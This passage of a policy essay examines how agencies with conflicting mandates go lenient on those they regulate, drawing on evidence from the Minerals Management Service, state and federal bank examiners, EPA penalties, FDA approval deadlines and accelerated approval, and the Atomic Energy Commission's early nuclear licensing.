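Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, finds that agencies with more programs perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. Their staff are then less certain about priorities, which accounts for some of the poor performance. This result is more relevant to dual mandates than the earlier one. A mixed agency in the 2012 data might regulate one industry and pay for research in another, with no duty to promote either. An agency that must support and restrain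 the same firms is in much the same position as one that promotes an industry and also regulates it.

Even so, the data cannot show that splitting an agency that combines several tasks would help. Legislators may combine tasks because they are difficult to carry out separately, in which case mixed agencies would have harder jobs and might score badly under any structure. The scores also measure how far programs met their goals, not how often agencies punished violations.

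### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, collected royalties from oil and gas companies on federal land and offshore, managed offshore development, and regulated the safety of offshore drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig led to a spill of roughly 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the agency, blaming its "three distinct and conflicting missions." By October 2011 the department had divided the work among three new bodies.

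The old structure was easy to criticize because royalties depend on production, which strict safety regulation can slow. Congress also let the agency cover a substantial part of its budget from the revenue it collected, so tough enforcement could reduce the agency's funds.

There were also signs of capture. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that employees who handled royalties paid in oil and gas had accepted meals, trips and golf outings from the industry. A 2010 report found that staff at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana, one of five that oversaw drilling in the Gulf, had accepted gifts and gone hunting and fishing with people from the industry. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had known the people they inspected all their lives.

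Carrigan argues that the structure of the Minerals Management Service was less to blame than it seemed. Interior Secretary James Watt set up the agency in 1982 because the US Geological Survey had neglected royalty collection, and it and the Bureau of Land Management had failed to coordinate their offshore work. The new agency kept royalty collection and offshore energy in separate divisions with little contact, so Carrigan doubts that the pursuit of royalties weakened safety regulation.

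Offshore development and safety shared a division, and Carrigan accepts that development could therefore crowd out safety, but concludes that the agency favored development mainly because politicians and the public wanted more drilling. Congress also had a stake in the revenue. According to the Cato Institute review, Congress almost abolished the agency in the 1990s, and the agency's success in raising money from leases after a 1995 law on deepwater royalties then helped secure its future.

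If Carrigan is right, the leniency resembled forbearance more than a design fault, and the breakup left its main cause in place. But one case cannot separate the two explanations, because political pressure and the shared division worked together. Politicians who wanted more drilling could press a single agency head responsible for both development and safety. The head of a separate safety agency might have resisted longer or given in to the same demands. Neither explanation accounts well for the gifts to inspectors, which look more like capture.

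In *Structuring Regulators*, Carrigan and Poole (2015) reviewed research on how governments organize regulators. They concluded that structure affects regulators' performance but does not fully determine it, and that the professional backgrounds of staff and the physical distance between divisions can strengthen or undo what legislators intended.

### Two examiners at the same bank

Bank supervision allows a cleaner comparison, because state and federal examiners in the United States apply the same rules to the same banks. A simple comparison of banks under different regulators would be misleading. Banks can choose their regulator by changing their charter, so a lenient regulator may attract risky banks as well as make banks riskier. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for example, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 after its previous regulators became more critical of its lending.

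Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* by using a policy that followed a 1994 law. To reduce paperwork, state and federal examiners began taking turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The calendar determined whose turn it was, so neither side should have seen the same bank in systematically worse condition. The study covers examinations from 1996 to 2010, each of which ended in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 based on the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

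Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners. They made 62 percent of the downgrades and 69 percent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, but 45 percent of the upgrades. On average, switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the rating's typical variation over time. The difference was largest for management quality, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

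Banks also behaved differently under federal supervision. They reported more bad loans and lower profits and held more capital, although these effects were small. Their lending did not grow more slowly. Some of the changes began in the two quarters before a federal examiner was due, which suggests that banks were preparing for a stricter inspection. Since the rules had not changed, this is a direct sign that the credibility of enforcement affected how banks behaved.

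Agarwal and colleagues then looked at why state examiners were more lenient, by checking where and when the gap between the two was widest. These are their estimates for a change of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, in each factor:

| Change | How much wider the gap became |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment in the state | About 50% |
| Larger bank | About 30% |
| Lower-quality examiners, judged by how few later found jobs in finance | About 25% |
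| Slower growth in local house prices | About 20% |
| Less spending on training examiners | About 10% |

The effect of unemployment is what the theory of time inconsistency predicts. State regulators were most lenient when a crackdown would have done the most harm to the local economy, which is also when weak banks most need attention. The results for training and staff quality suggest that some of the leniency came from a lack of capacity rather than from choice.

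The abstract of an earlier version of the study, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), named capture by the industry as a partial explanation, but the 2013 version found no support for it. Examiners were stricter in states where more of them later moved to financial firms, the opposite of what one would expect if they were going easy on future employers.

Larger banks resemble strategic firms more than smaller banks do, but their better treatment could have several explanations. They pay higher fees to state regulators, employ more people, are harder to examine and can more easily afford to switch to a federal charter.

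It is also hard to show that the leniency did damage. A bank was about 40 percent more likely to become a "problem bank," rated 4 or 5, if the gap between its harsher federal ratings and its state ratings had been one standard deviation larger in the past. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero, because useful lending involves risk.

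They also thought it unlikely that the arrangement was an efficient way to alternate quick state checks with thorough federal ones, because state examiners partly reversed federal downgrades and were most lenient in bad times. When alternation replaced annual federal examinations, ratings improved and banks reported fewer bad loans than similar banks outside the system. Sharing examinations with a more lenient regulator thus seems to have weakened supervision overall, even though the stricter regulator still did every other examination.

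These results come mostly from small, healthy banks. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination took part in the alternation, and in 1996 the average bank had assets of $95 million or $160 million, depending on its federal regulator. Federal regulators are not always strict with large banks, either. Washington Mutual, with about $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008 while two federal agencies supervised it, and a congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delays caused by their inconsistent oversight.

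Two of the four economists also had ties to the Federal Reserve, one of the federal supervisors in the comparison. When the association of state bank supervisors sent the economists comments on an early version of the study, it addressed these two at Federal Reserve banks (CSBS 2012).

### Political connections and pollution penalties

The same regulator can also treat companies differently. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021) studied how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced the Clean Air Act against companies that had donated to candidates for Congress.

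Heitz and colleagues looked at elections between 1980 and 2010 that the winner took by less than five percentage points. Luck plays a large part in such races, so companies that backed narrow winners are a good match for those that backed narrow losers. Comparing companies that donate with those that do not would reveal little, because the two groups differ. For each company, the researchers calculated the share of its candidates in close races who won, then compared that share with the company's penalties the following year.

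Companies whose candidates won faced as many investigations as the others, but fewer penalties. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of a company's candidates who won reduced its total penalties by about 4.4 percent. By the same estimate, a company whose candidates all won would have penalties about 13 percent lower than one whose candidates all lost. These percentages are rough, because most companies had no penalty in a given year and the statistical method does not work well with zeros.

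Cleaner factories do not appear to explain the difference. Air monitors within two miles of the companies' plants showed no clear difference in pollution, apart from weak evidence that connected companies emitted more carbon monoxide. Officials therefore seem to have shown leniency after the investigations, when they decided whether to impose a penalty and how large it should be. Bozçağa and Holland looked for this kind of leniency by following cases from one office to the next.

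The effect was stronger for companies that mattered more to politicians, including large donors, companies headquartered in the politician's state, and companies in one of that state's three largest industries by sales or employment. For the three largest industries by sales, the estimates imply a further reduction in penalties of about 14 percent for each standard deviation. Connections also helped more when the politician was senior, belonged to the majority party, or sat on a committee that dealt with the environment or the agency's budget.

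Heitz and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that a company's penalties rose after a politician it had supported lost office, so the favorable treatment may have ended when the politician left. By a test drawn from Gordon and Hafer's work, this suggests political influence over the agency rather than capture by the industry.

The study provides only limited evidence about strategic industries. It covers publicly traded companies, one environmental law and a period that ended in 2010, when new rules made donations harder to trace. Its use of close races isolates the effect of political connections rather than the effect of a company's importance. Connections were more valuable to companies that were important to a state's economy, but the study cannot show how the EPA would treat a company that was vital to national security and had made no political donations.

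The lower penalties also did not lead to a clear increase in pollution. If companies had stopped taking the rules seriously, their emissions should eventually have risen. The reduction in penalties may have been too small to matter. In the simple model of deterrence, a company that complies by a comfortable margin will still comply if the expected fine falls by 4 percent. Companies also could not know in advance which candidates would win, and the study measured emissions only in the following year. A large, lasting reduction that companies could count on might have a different effect.

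## Drug approval: measured effects of deadlines and accelerated approval

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first persuade the FDA that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its known risks. The company runs the trials, and the agency's reviewers examine the full reports. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA watches for side effects through a reporting system. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians, describes this system as underdeveloped.

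In 1992 the United States changed this process in two ways to get drugs to patients sooner. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies began paying fees that the FDA spends on reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. The deadline for a standard drug was 12 months, which a 1997 law cut to 10. The deadline is six months for a "priority" drug, one that improves significantly on existing treatments or treats a disease with no satisfactory treatment.

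The second change was accelerated approval. For a serious disease that lacks good treatments, the FDA may approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor shrinkage that stands in for what patients care about. The effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, a phrase that neither federal law nor the FDA defines, according to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025). In exchange, the company must run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw it if the trial fails or the company never finishes the trial.

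Accelerated approval is the closest precedent for letting companies deploy a technology now and prove its safety later. The company can sell the drug immediately but must commit to providing further evidence years later, when the regulator has to enforce that commitment against a product people already use. A review deadline involves no such commitment. Neither does a simple postponement, such as the European Union's delay of its requirements for high-risk AI systems, because the company has not yet promised anything. The parallel is imperfect because the missing evidence mostly concerns whether the drug works, and the FDA has already reviewed the safety results from early trials.

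### Approvals just before the deadline

The fee deadlines gave the FDA a strong reason to hurry. The agency had to meet them for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). Anyone can see a missed deadline, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that effort will shift toward the measurable task in this situation.

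Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, tested the effect of deadlines on drug safety with Zucker and Avorn in a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with those it approved at other times, and counted how many later received a "black box" warning (a prominent safety notice on the label) or left the market for safety reasons. The first published figures were 14 percent for drugs approved near a deadline and 3 percent for the rest.

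The FDA then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but replied that the agency's own records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. That is roughly 13 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 others. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a gap, but with so few cases, the result depends a good deal on which warnings are counted.

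For the 2012 study, Carpenter and three other colleagues first looked at the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. In the sixth month, a priority drug was about 17 times as likely to be approved under the six-month deadline as before deadlines existed, though the margin of error is wide. Approvals of standard drugs surged in month 12 while the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after the 1997 law shortened it. Because the surge moved when the deadline did, the deadline was almost certainly the cause.

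The researchers then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. After adjusting for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Data on the FDA's outside advisory committees suggested this may be because reviewers short of time cut back their final discussions, including those about what to put on the label and how to manage risks.

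Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, economists at the FDA, also disputed these results in *Time Enough for Safety*, objecting that the study left out obvious alternative explanations and still contained clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. They were defending their employer's record, but that does not make their corrections wrong. One alternative explanation is that difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, although the most difficult would tend to run past it and end up in the comparison group. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of the research, describes the connection as potential, which seems right for safety, but the evidence that deadlines changed the timing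 of decisions is much stronger.

Faster drug approval may save more lives than it loses, even if hurried approvals are riskier. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews under the user-fee law brought patients and companies a combined gain worth $14 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life years. They estimated that drugs submitted under the first two versions of the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of at most 56,000 life years. They called this an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that none of the withdrawn drugs helped anyone.

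The bound of 56,000 life years is reliable only if the count of people harmed is accurate. Heart attacks are common among older patients, so a doctor may not report one as a side effect of a painkiller. In *The Lancet* in 2005, Graham and colleagues estimated that the arthritis drug Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States. If 44 percent of them were fatal, as their figures imply, and each person who died lost a year and a half of life, even the lower estimate would exceed the bound. An FDA official dismissed the estimate as based on a model built on assumptions, and the agency might have approved Vioxx even after a slower review. Still, the harm from one widely prescribed drug could plausibly have offset much or all of the gain from faster review.

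### What happened to the promised trials

More than one in ten new drugs approved since 1992 received accelerated approval, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. In September 2022, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, published *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. MedPath's *FDA Watchdog Report Reveals One-Third of Accelerated Approval Drugs Lack Confirmatory Trial* reported that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials.

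Craven (2022), in *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*, reported that four applications were more than five years past their deadlines. Craven also wrote that more than a third of applications had missed their original trial dates, but that share matches the share of trials that were incomplete and probably overstates how many were late. Incomplete trials were not necessarily late, because the FDA had granted 70 of the 278 approvals in 2020 and 2021, and many of those trials could hardly have finished.

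The FDA has seldom penalized companies for delays. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, who studied the timing of confirmatory trials for drugs approved between 2012 and 2021, concluded that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays," as HCPLive, a medical news site, reported. Some years earlier, the agency had admitted that it had never fined a company for failing to meet its obligations after approval, according to The People's Pharmacy, a consumer site. But in the same exchange, FDA staff said that 88 percent of all required studies after approval were on their original schedules in 2015. Companies may therefore meet most of these obligations without any fines, partly because they want to win regular approval.

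Cancer drugs account for most accelerated approvals and have the best data. Edward Cliff, Ian Liu and Aaron Kesselheim followed approvals that were at least five years old, and the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) summarized their results in *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) and *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cover longer periods. All three studies count approved uses rather than drugs, because the FDA may approve one drug for several cancers.

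| Source | Uses and approval dates | Converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | No final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACR | 46, from 2013 to 2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, from 2012 to 2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, from 1992 to 2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |

Most promised trials thus eventually lead to a decision. But in Cliff's data, the FDA had converted 63 percent of the uses to regular approval, while only 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. Another 41 percent had shown no such benefit, and the remaining 15 percent had no results yet, according to Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024). In the larger group of approvals from 2013 to 2023, 29 of 48 conversions were based on surrogate measures. In one case, the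 FDA granted regular approval even though the confirmatory trial was negative.

The agency can defend some of these decisions. In a slow-growing cancer, a survival benefit may take many years to appear, and patients' later treatments can obscure it. Cliff accepts that the right measure depends on the tumor and recommends good data on quality of life in such cases. Still, when both the first approval and the confirmation rely on surrogates, a company can fulfill its promise without showing whether the drug helps patients live longer or better, which the FDA left open at the first approval.

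Withdrawals have been slow. In Tibau's data, the median time from accelerated approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years, and for a quarter of withdrawn uses it was at least 7.9 years. In the AACR report, however, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years among uses approved between 2013 and 2017. Part of that fall reflects shorter follow-up, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have been on the market for 9.9 years when Cliff presented the results in 2024. The trend is also based on only about ten withdrawals.

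Drugs tend to keep accelerated approval longer for uses without a proven survival benefit. Tibau and colleagues found that uses with a proven survival benefit reached regular approval in a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others. For breast cancer, Naci and colleagues found that uses without a survival benefit kept their accelerated approval for an average of 36 months, more than twice as long as those with one. A company that expects disappointing results has a reason to delay them, since it can sell the drug in the meantime. But small benefits also take longer to detect than large ones, so the pattern does not prove that companies stalled.

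### Aduhelm and the 2022 reform

In 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The surrogate was a reduction in amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, and experts disagreed sharply over whether removing the plaque would help patients. The controversy prompted the inspector general's work on accelerated approval.

A second report, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (January 2025), examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three. BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* identifies them as Aduhelm, Sarepta's muscular dystrophy drug Exondys and Covis's Makena. The OIG report found that the FDA approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers, its advisory committees or both. For two of them, the FDA considered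 analyses that were not in the company's original plan. This goes against recommended practice because a company can search its data afterwards for a favorable result. The file for one drug lacked records of some meetings with the company. Aduhelm and Makena have since left the market, and the confirmatory trial for Exondys is late.

The inspector general had picked the 24 drugs for closer study, so three out of 24 isn't an estimate of how often the FDA makes such decisions. The cases do show that the agency sometimes relaxed its practice when approving drugs. Its own staff and advisers had objected, so a lack of expertise does not explain these decisions.

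A law Congress passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before accelerated approval, or to start it within a set time afterwards. It requires companies to report progress every six months. The law also simplified the withdrawal procedure, and an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency could now remove drugs more quickly, as Medical Xpress (2024) reported.

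Some evidence supports the requirement to start confirmatory trials early. Among uses that reached regular approval, Tibau and colleagues found a median wait of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already under way at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it was not. The difference was similar when they included withdrawn uses. Some of it may reflect the companies and drugs involved, because a company with a promising drug and plenty of money is more likely to start its next trial early. Tibau and colleagues also left out 34 uses still awaiting an outcome, so the typical delay is probably longer than these medians.

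No published results yet show whether the reform has worked. Tibau's data cover approvals through 2022, the year Congress passed the law, and Naci's cover approvals through 2020. Uses that convert typically take about three years to do so, so approvals from 2023 are only now old enough for a meaningful comparison. Early results could also mislead, because they would include only the approvals that reached an outcome quickly.

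A reform Congress passed in 2007 gives some reason for caution. It let the FDA order studies after approval, require safety label changes and monitor drugs more actively. Researchers later reviewed 560 drugs and found no significant change in the overall time to a drug's first safety action, although some kinds of action came earlier, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

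The FDA also has fewer people to use its new powers. In April 2025 the Trump administration cut about 3,500 positions, affecting more than one in six employees. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a medical review, reports that the division handling drug information and safety reports lost between 75 and 90 percent of its staff. If confirmatory trials are delayed again, it will be hard to tell whether the reform failed or the agency lacked the staff to apply it.

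### Speed for national priorities

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which offered a much faster review to drugs that served the government's aims. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, lists five priorities, any one of which could qualify a drug: responding to a public health crisis, delivering an innovative therapy, meeting a large unmet medical need, bringing production or supply chains to the United States, and making drugs more affordable. The last two concern economic policy more than patients' need for a particular drug.

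The program aimed to cut review times from 10–12 months to one or two months. A company could submit its application in parts and had closer contact with reviewers, whose recommendation went to a council of experts and senior officials. The relevant FDA center still made the final decision and applied the usual legal standards. A voucher therefore gave an application priority without relaxing the evidence requirements, and it was not forbearance as Holland defines it.

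By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. The approved drugs included a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy and the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss. In April 2026 President Trump ordered faster work on psychedelic treatments, and the FDA gave vouchers to three companies testing psilocybin or methylone for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. It had approved none of those drugs by November.

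Critics asked whether the program favored companies that did what Trump wanted, such as lowering their prices. Affordability was itself a qualifying priority, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had met the criteria or was being rewarded for doing what he wanted. *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reported that experts repeatedly questioned how the FDA chose the winners. Even industry groups wanted more openness, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*.

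The program's status is in dispute. Commissioner Marty Makary, who launched it, left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported on November 12 that the agency had shelved the program, and one source said that applications submitted under it do not advance. HHS says the pilot continues and the FDA is refining it after a public hearing in June. Career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still under review. The FDA had only an acting commissioner in early December, and some analysts expected that to last for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

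It is too early to judge the safety of the voucher drugs. Carpenter and colleagues needed hundreds of drugs and years of later warnings to measure the effect of deadlines, and this program has produced only 12 approvals, all recent. Its targets are far shorter than the deadlines in that study, so if haste does lead to worse decisions, the harm is likely to appear among these drugs. The program has already shown how much this kind of favor depends on particular officials. Companies that planned around a two-month review learned within about a year that they might not get one, whereas Congress has repeatedly renewed the 1992 deadlines, which have stayed in place under many commissioners.

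### Enforcing a promise once patients have the drug

Before approval, the FDA can enforce its demands by waiting, because the company earns nothing until it complies. After approval, the agency must act, and its main sanction is to withdraw a medicine from people who are using it and may believe it is keeping them alive. The FDA therefore has less reason to carry out a threat of withdrawal than to make one, a problem known as time inconsistency. It still does carry out the threat, and nearly a fifth of accelerated cancer approvals have been withdrawn.

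Converting an accelerated approval to full approval too early weakens the agency further. Cliff said that the FDA then "relinquishes significant leverage", because it becomes harder to get further trials finished on time or to remove the drug. A regulator is most likely to get later evidence if the work is already under way when it grants permission, and if it withholds something the company wants until the results arrive. Fines could offer an option between doing nothing and withdrawing a drug, but the FDA's record provides little evidence on how well they would work.

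These studies measure delays and outcomes, not what companies believed about enforcement, so they don't show that leniency over confirmatory trials made companies less afraid of other FDA rules. A company may also miss a trial deadline because patients who can get the new drug from their doctor are unwilling to join a study in which they might receive the older treatment.

Patients' needs are also the strongest reason not to require full proof before approval. The FDA created accelerated approval in response to patient advocates, and Tibau and colleagues cite research finding that it has brought important drugs to market about three years sooner. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 essay on the costs of delay, points out that a dying patient loses much less by trying an ineffective drug than by missing an effective one. It cites an analysis concluding that, for pancreatic cancer,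 regulators should accept a roughly 25 percent chance of approving a drug that does not work, compared with the usual 2.5 percent. This reasoning applies best when the person taking the risk also stands to benefit, and much less well to products that can harm bystanders.

Naci and colleagues estimated how much life early access to cancer drugs added for patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over. They combined survival results from trials with estimates of how many patients took each drug before the FDA converted its accelerated approval to regular approval or withdrew it. Between 2012 and 2022, about 179,000 people gained a total of about 76,000 years of life, an average of roughly five months each. Three of the 90 uses studied, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of the gains, while 41 uses yielded no gain and four appear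 to have shortened lives.

Seventeen percent of the patients took a drug for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew, and in 2020 the figure was 26 percent. The additional cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, compared with a common US benchmark of $100,000 to $150,000. When Naci and colleagues limited early access in their analysis to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life gained fell by about a third, to $179,000. Better enforcement of the trial deadlines could therefore preserve much of the value of early access while reducing what Medicare spends on drugs that do not extend life.

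Naci and colleagues note that some people with advanced cancer would choose an unproven drug over waiting, but that many want to be sure a treatment will improve their chances of survival. Early approval gives the first group what it wants, but the second group can't get that assurance unless companies finish the trials they promised.

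## Nuclear power: what the archives show about a promoter that regulates

The drug studies measure outcomes, and it is hard to tell from outcomes why officials were lenient. Historians of early American nuclear power can read what officials told one another. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated the industry until January 1975, kept its staff papers, letters and records of private meetings. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984) uses these papers to trace regulation from 1946 to 1962, and *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992) continues to 1971. Both historians worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work. They report that the NRC let them reach their own conclusions, and they criticize the AEC freely.

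Papers like these can show what officials knew, the order in which they acted and the reasons they gave colleagues, but not what a different agency would have done. Officials may also withhold their real reasons in meetings where minutes are taken.

### Two duties and a limit on liability

Congress created the AEC in 1946 mainly to make nuclear weapons. That year's Atomic Energy Act gave the government a monopoly over nuclear fuel and the plants that produced or used it, so there was no private industry to regulate. The 1954 act let companies own reactors. It told the AEC to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful uses of atomic energy and to protect public health and safety, which gave the agency a dual mandate on top of its weapons work. According to Mazuzan and Walker, legislators argued at length about patents and fuel ownership but hardly discussed what the dangers were. Congress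 left the safety standards to the AEC.

Both parties considered the industry strategic. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted private companies to lead it, while many Democrats wanted the government to build reactors itself because they feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee called it "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat."

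Companies hesitated to enter nuclear power without insurance. By 1956 private insurers had pooled enough money to offer about $60 million to $65 million of cover for each plant, four times the most they had offered any other industry. But a severe accident could cost far more. The AEC's staff advised that the case for government cover should depend on whether companies would build plants without it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 committed the government to pay up to $500 million beyond the private insurance and limited the industry's total liability for an accident to the two sums combined.

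The AEC had asked Congress to set no ceiling, because it saw "no sound basis" for any particular figure. It estimated that a reactor the size of one planned near Chicago could cause up to $900 million of property damage if it released all its radioactive material. A government study in March 1957 put the worst case for a large reactor at $7 billion. Congress kept to a ceiling of $500 million. Representative Chet Holifield, a Democrat who supported nuclear power, had objected to the 1956 version of the bill because it would let companies take undue risks with public safety.

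The limit excused no violation, so it was not forbearance, but it weakened the threat of lawsuits. That threat can deter carelessness even when a regulator does not, so weakening it left more of the deterrence to the AEC. The limit also helped accident victims, who could otherwise have had to sue a bankrupt utility.

### The Fermi reactor: a permit before the proof

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, between Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, which the companies later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, a type meant to produce more fuel than it consumes, and was cooled by liquid sodium. Two months before they applied, the core of the AEC's own small breeder in Idaho had partly melted during an experiment.

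The AEC relied on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, to judge such plans. On June 6 the committee reported that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It doubted that research would settle the question by the planned opening in 1959 or 1960. Some members wanted a full-scale prototype at a remote site first. One member, Harvey Brooks of Harvard, warned that new designs always bring surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail."

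On June 28 members of a House subcommittee pressed the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, about the slow pace of reactor construction. Strauss replied that the companies would break ground on August 8 and that he intended to be there, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant a permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the safety committee's conclusions into the record while asking for more research money. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee overseeing the AEC, demanded the full report. The AEC sent it with a request for confidentiality, and Anderson's staff sent it back. The AEC refused to show the report to the governor of Michigan and did not release it until October.

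The commissioners voted three to one on August 1 to issue the permit, with Murray opposed. Their staff agreed that nobody could yet show the reactor would be safe, but expected the companies and the AEC to solve the problems before an operating license was due. Commissioner Harold Vance told the others that they would not ordinarily issue a permit until they were satisfied about safety, but that waiting "might delay a very important program." He added that the chances of solving the problems were good and that the AEC would otherwise have refused. The majority kept the split vote out of the press release, and the AEC issued the permit on August 4, four days before the groundbreaking.

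Vance's remarks are unusually direct evidence that the AEC relaxed its normal standard because applying it would have slowed a program it wanted to succeed. The AEC still considered safety. The permit was conditional, the companies promised to carry out many of the tests the committee wanted, and the committee's chairman privately called the result "temporarily a happy solution." The opponents also had mixed motives. Anderson was feuding with Strauss, and the labor unions that challenged the permit favored publicly owned power. One union official wrote that the time was "ripe to expose" the decision because it showed Strauss putting private enterprise ahead of safety.

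The unions won in the court of appeals, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the AEC could wait until the operating license to make its final judgment on safety. Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that by then, with millions already spent, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant." Years later, economists named this problem time inconsistency. The FDA faces it too when it lets a company sell a drug before the confirmatory trial is complete.

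In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium in the Fermi reactor, and some of the fuel melted. The designers had added the plate late in the project as a safety measure, so this was the kind of surprise Brooks had in mind. The accident injured nobody and the plant contained nearly all the radioactive material, which supports the AEC's view that it could manage the risk. Nobody can know whether a prototype would have revealed the fault.

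Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the AEC's conduct made it look "overzealous in pursuing its promotional functions" and began to damage trust in it as a regulator. Congress responded in 1957 by giving the safety committee permanent legal status, making its reports public and requiring hearings on reactor applications. Forcing the agency to disclose its experts' doubts was a smaller step than splitting it, but it made it harder for the agency to repeat its conduct of the summer of 1956.

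### Calvert Cliffs: a narrow reading of the law

The National Environmental Policy Act took effect on January 1, 1970, and required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. Until then, the AEC had refused to regulate the hot water that power plants discharge into rivers and lakes, arguing that its authority covered only radiation. Federal courts agreed. But according to a short official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC opposed bills to give it that authority unless they held coal plants to the same conditions, because it feared that nuclear power would become less competitive.

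The AEC published its final rules under the new law in December 1970. Under them, the agency would rely on the environmental standards of other agencies instead of making its own assessment. Its licensing boards would consider environmental effects only if someone raised them, and in hearings announced before March 4, 1971, they would not consider effects other than radiation at all. Plants already under construction would not face a full environmental review until their owners applied to operate them.

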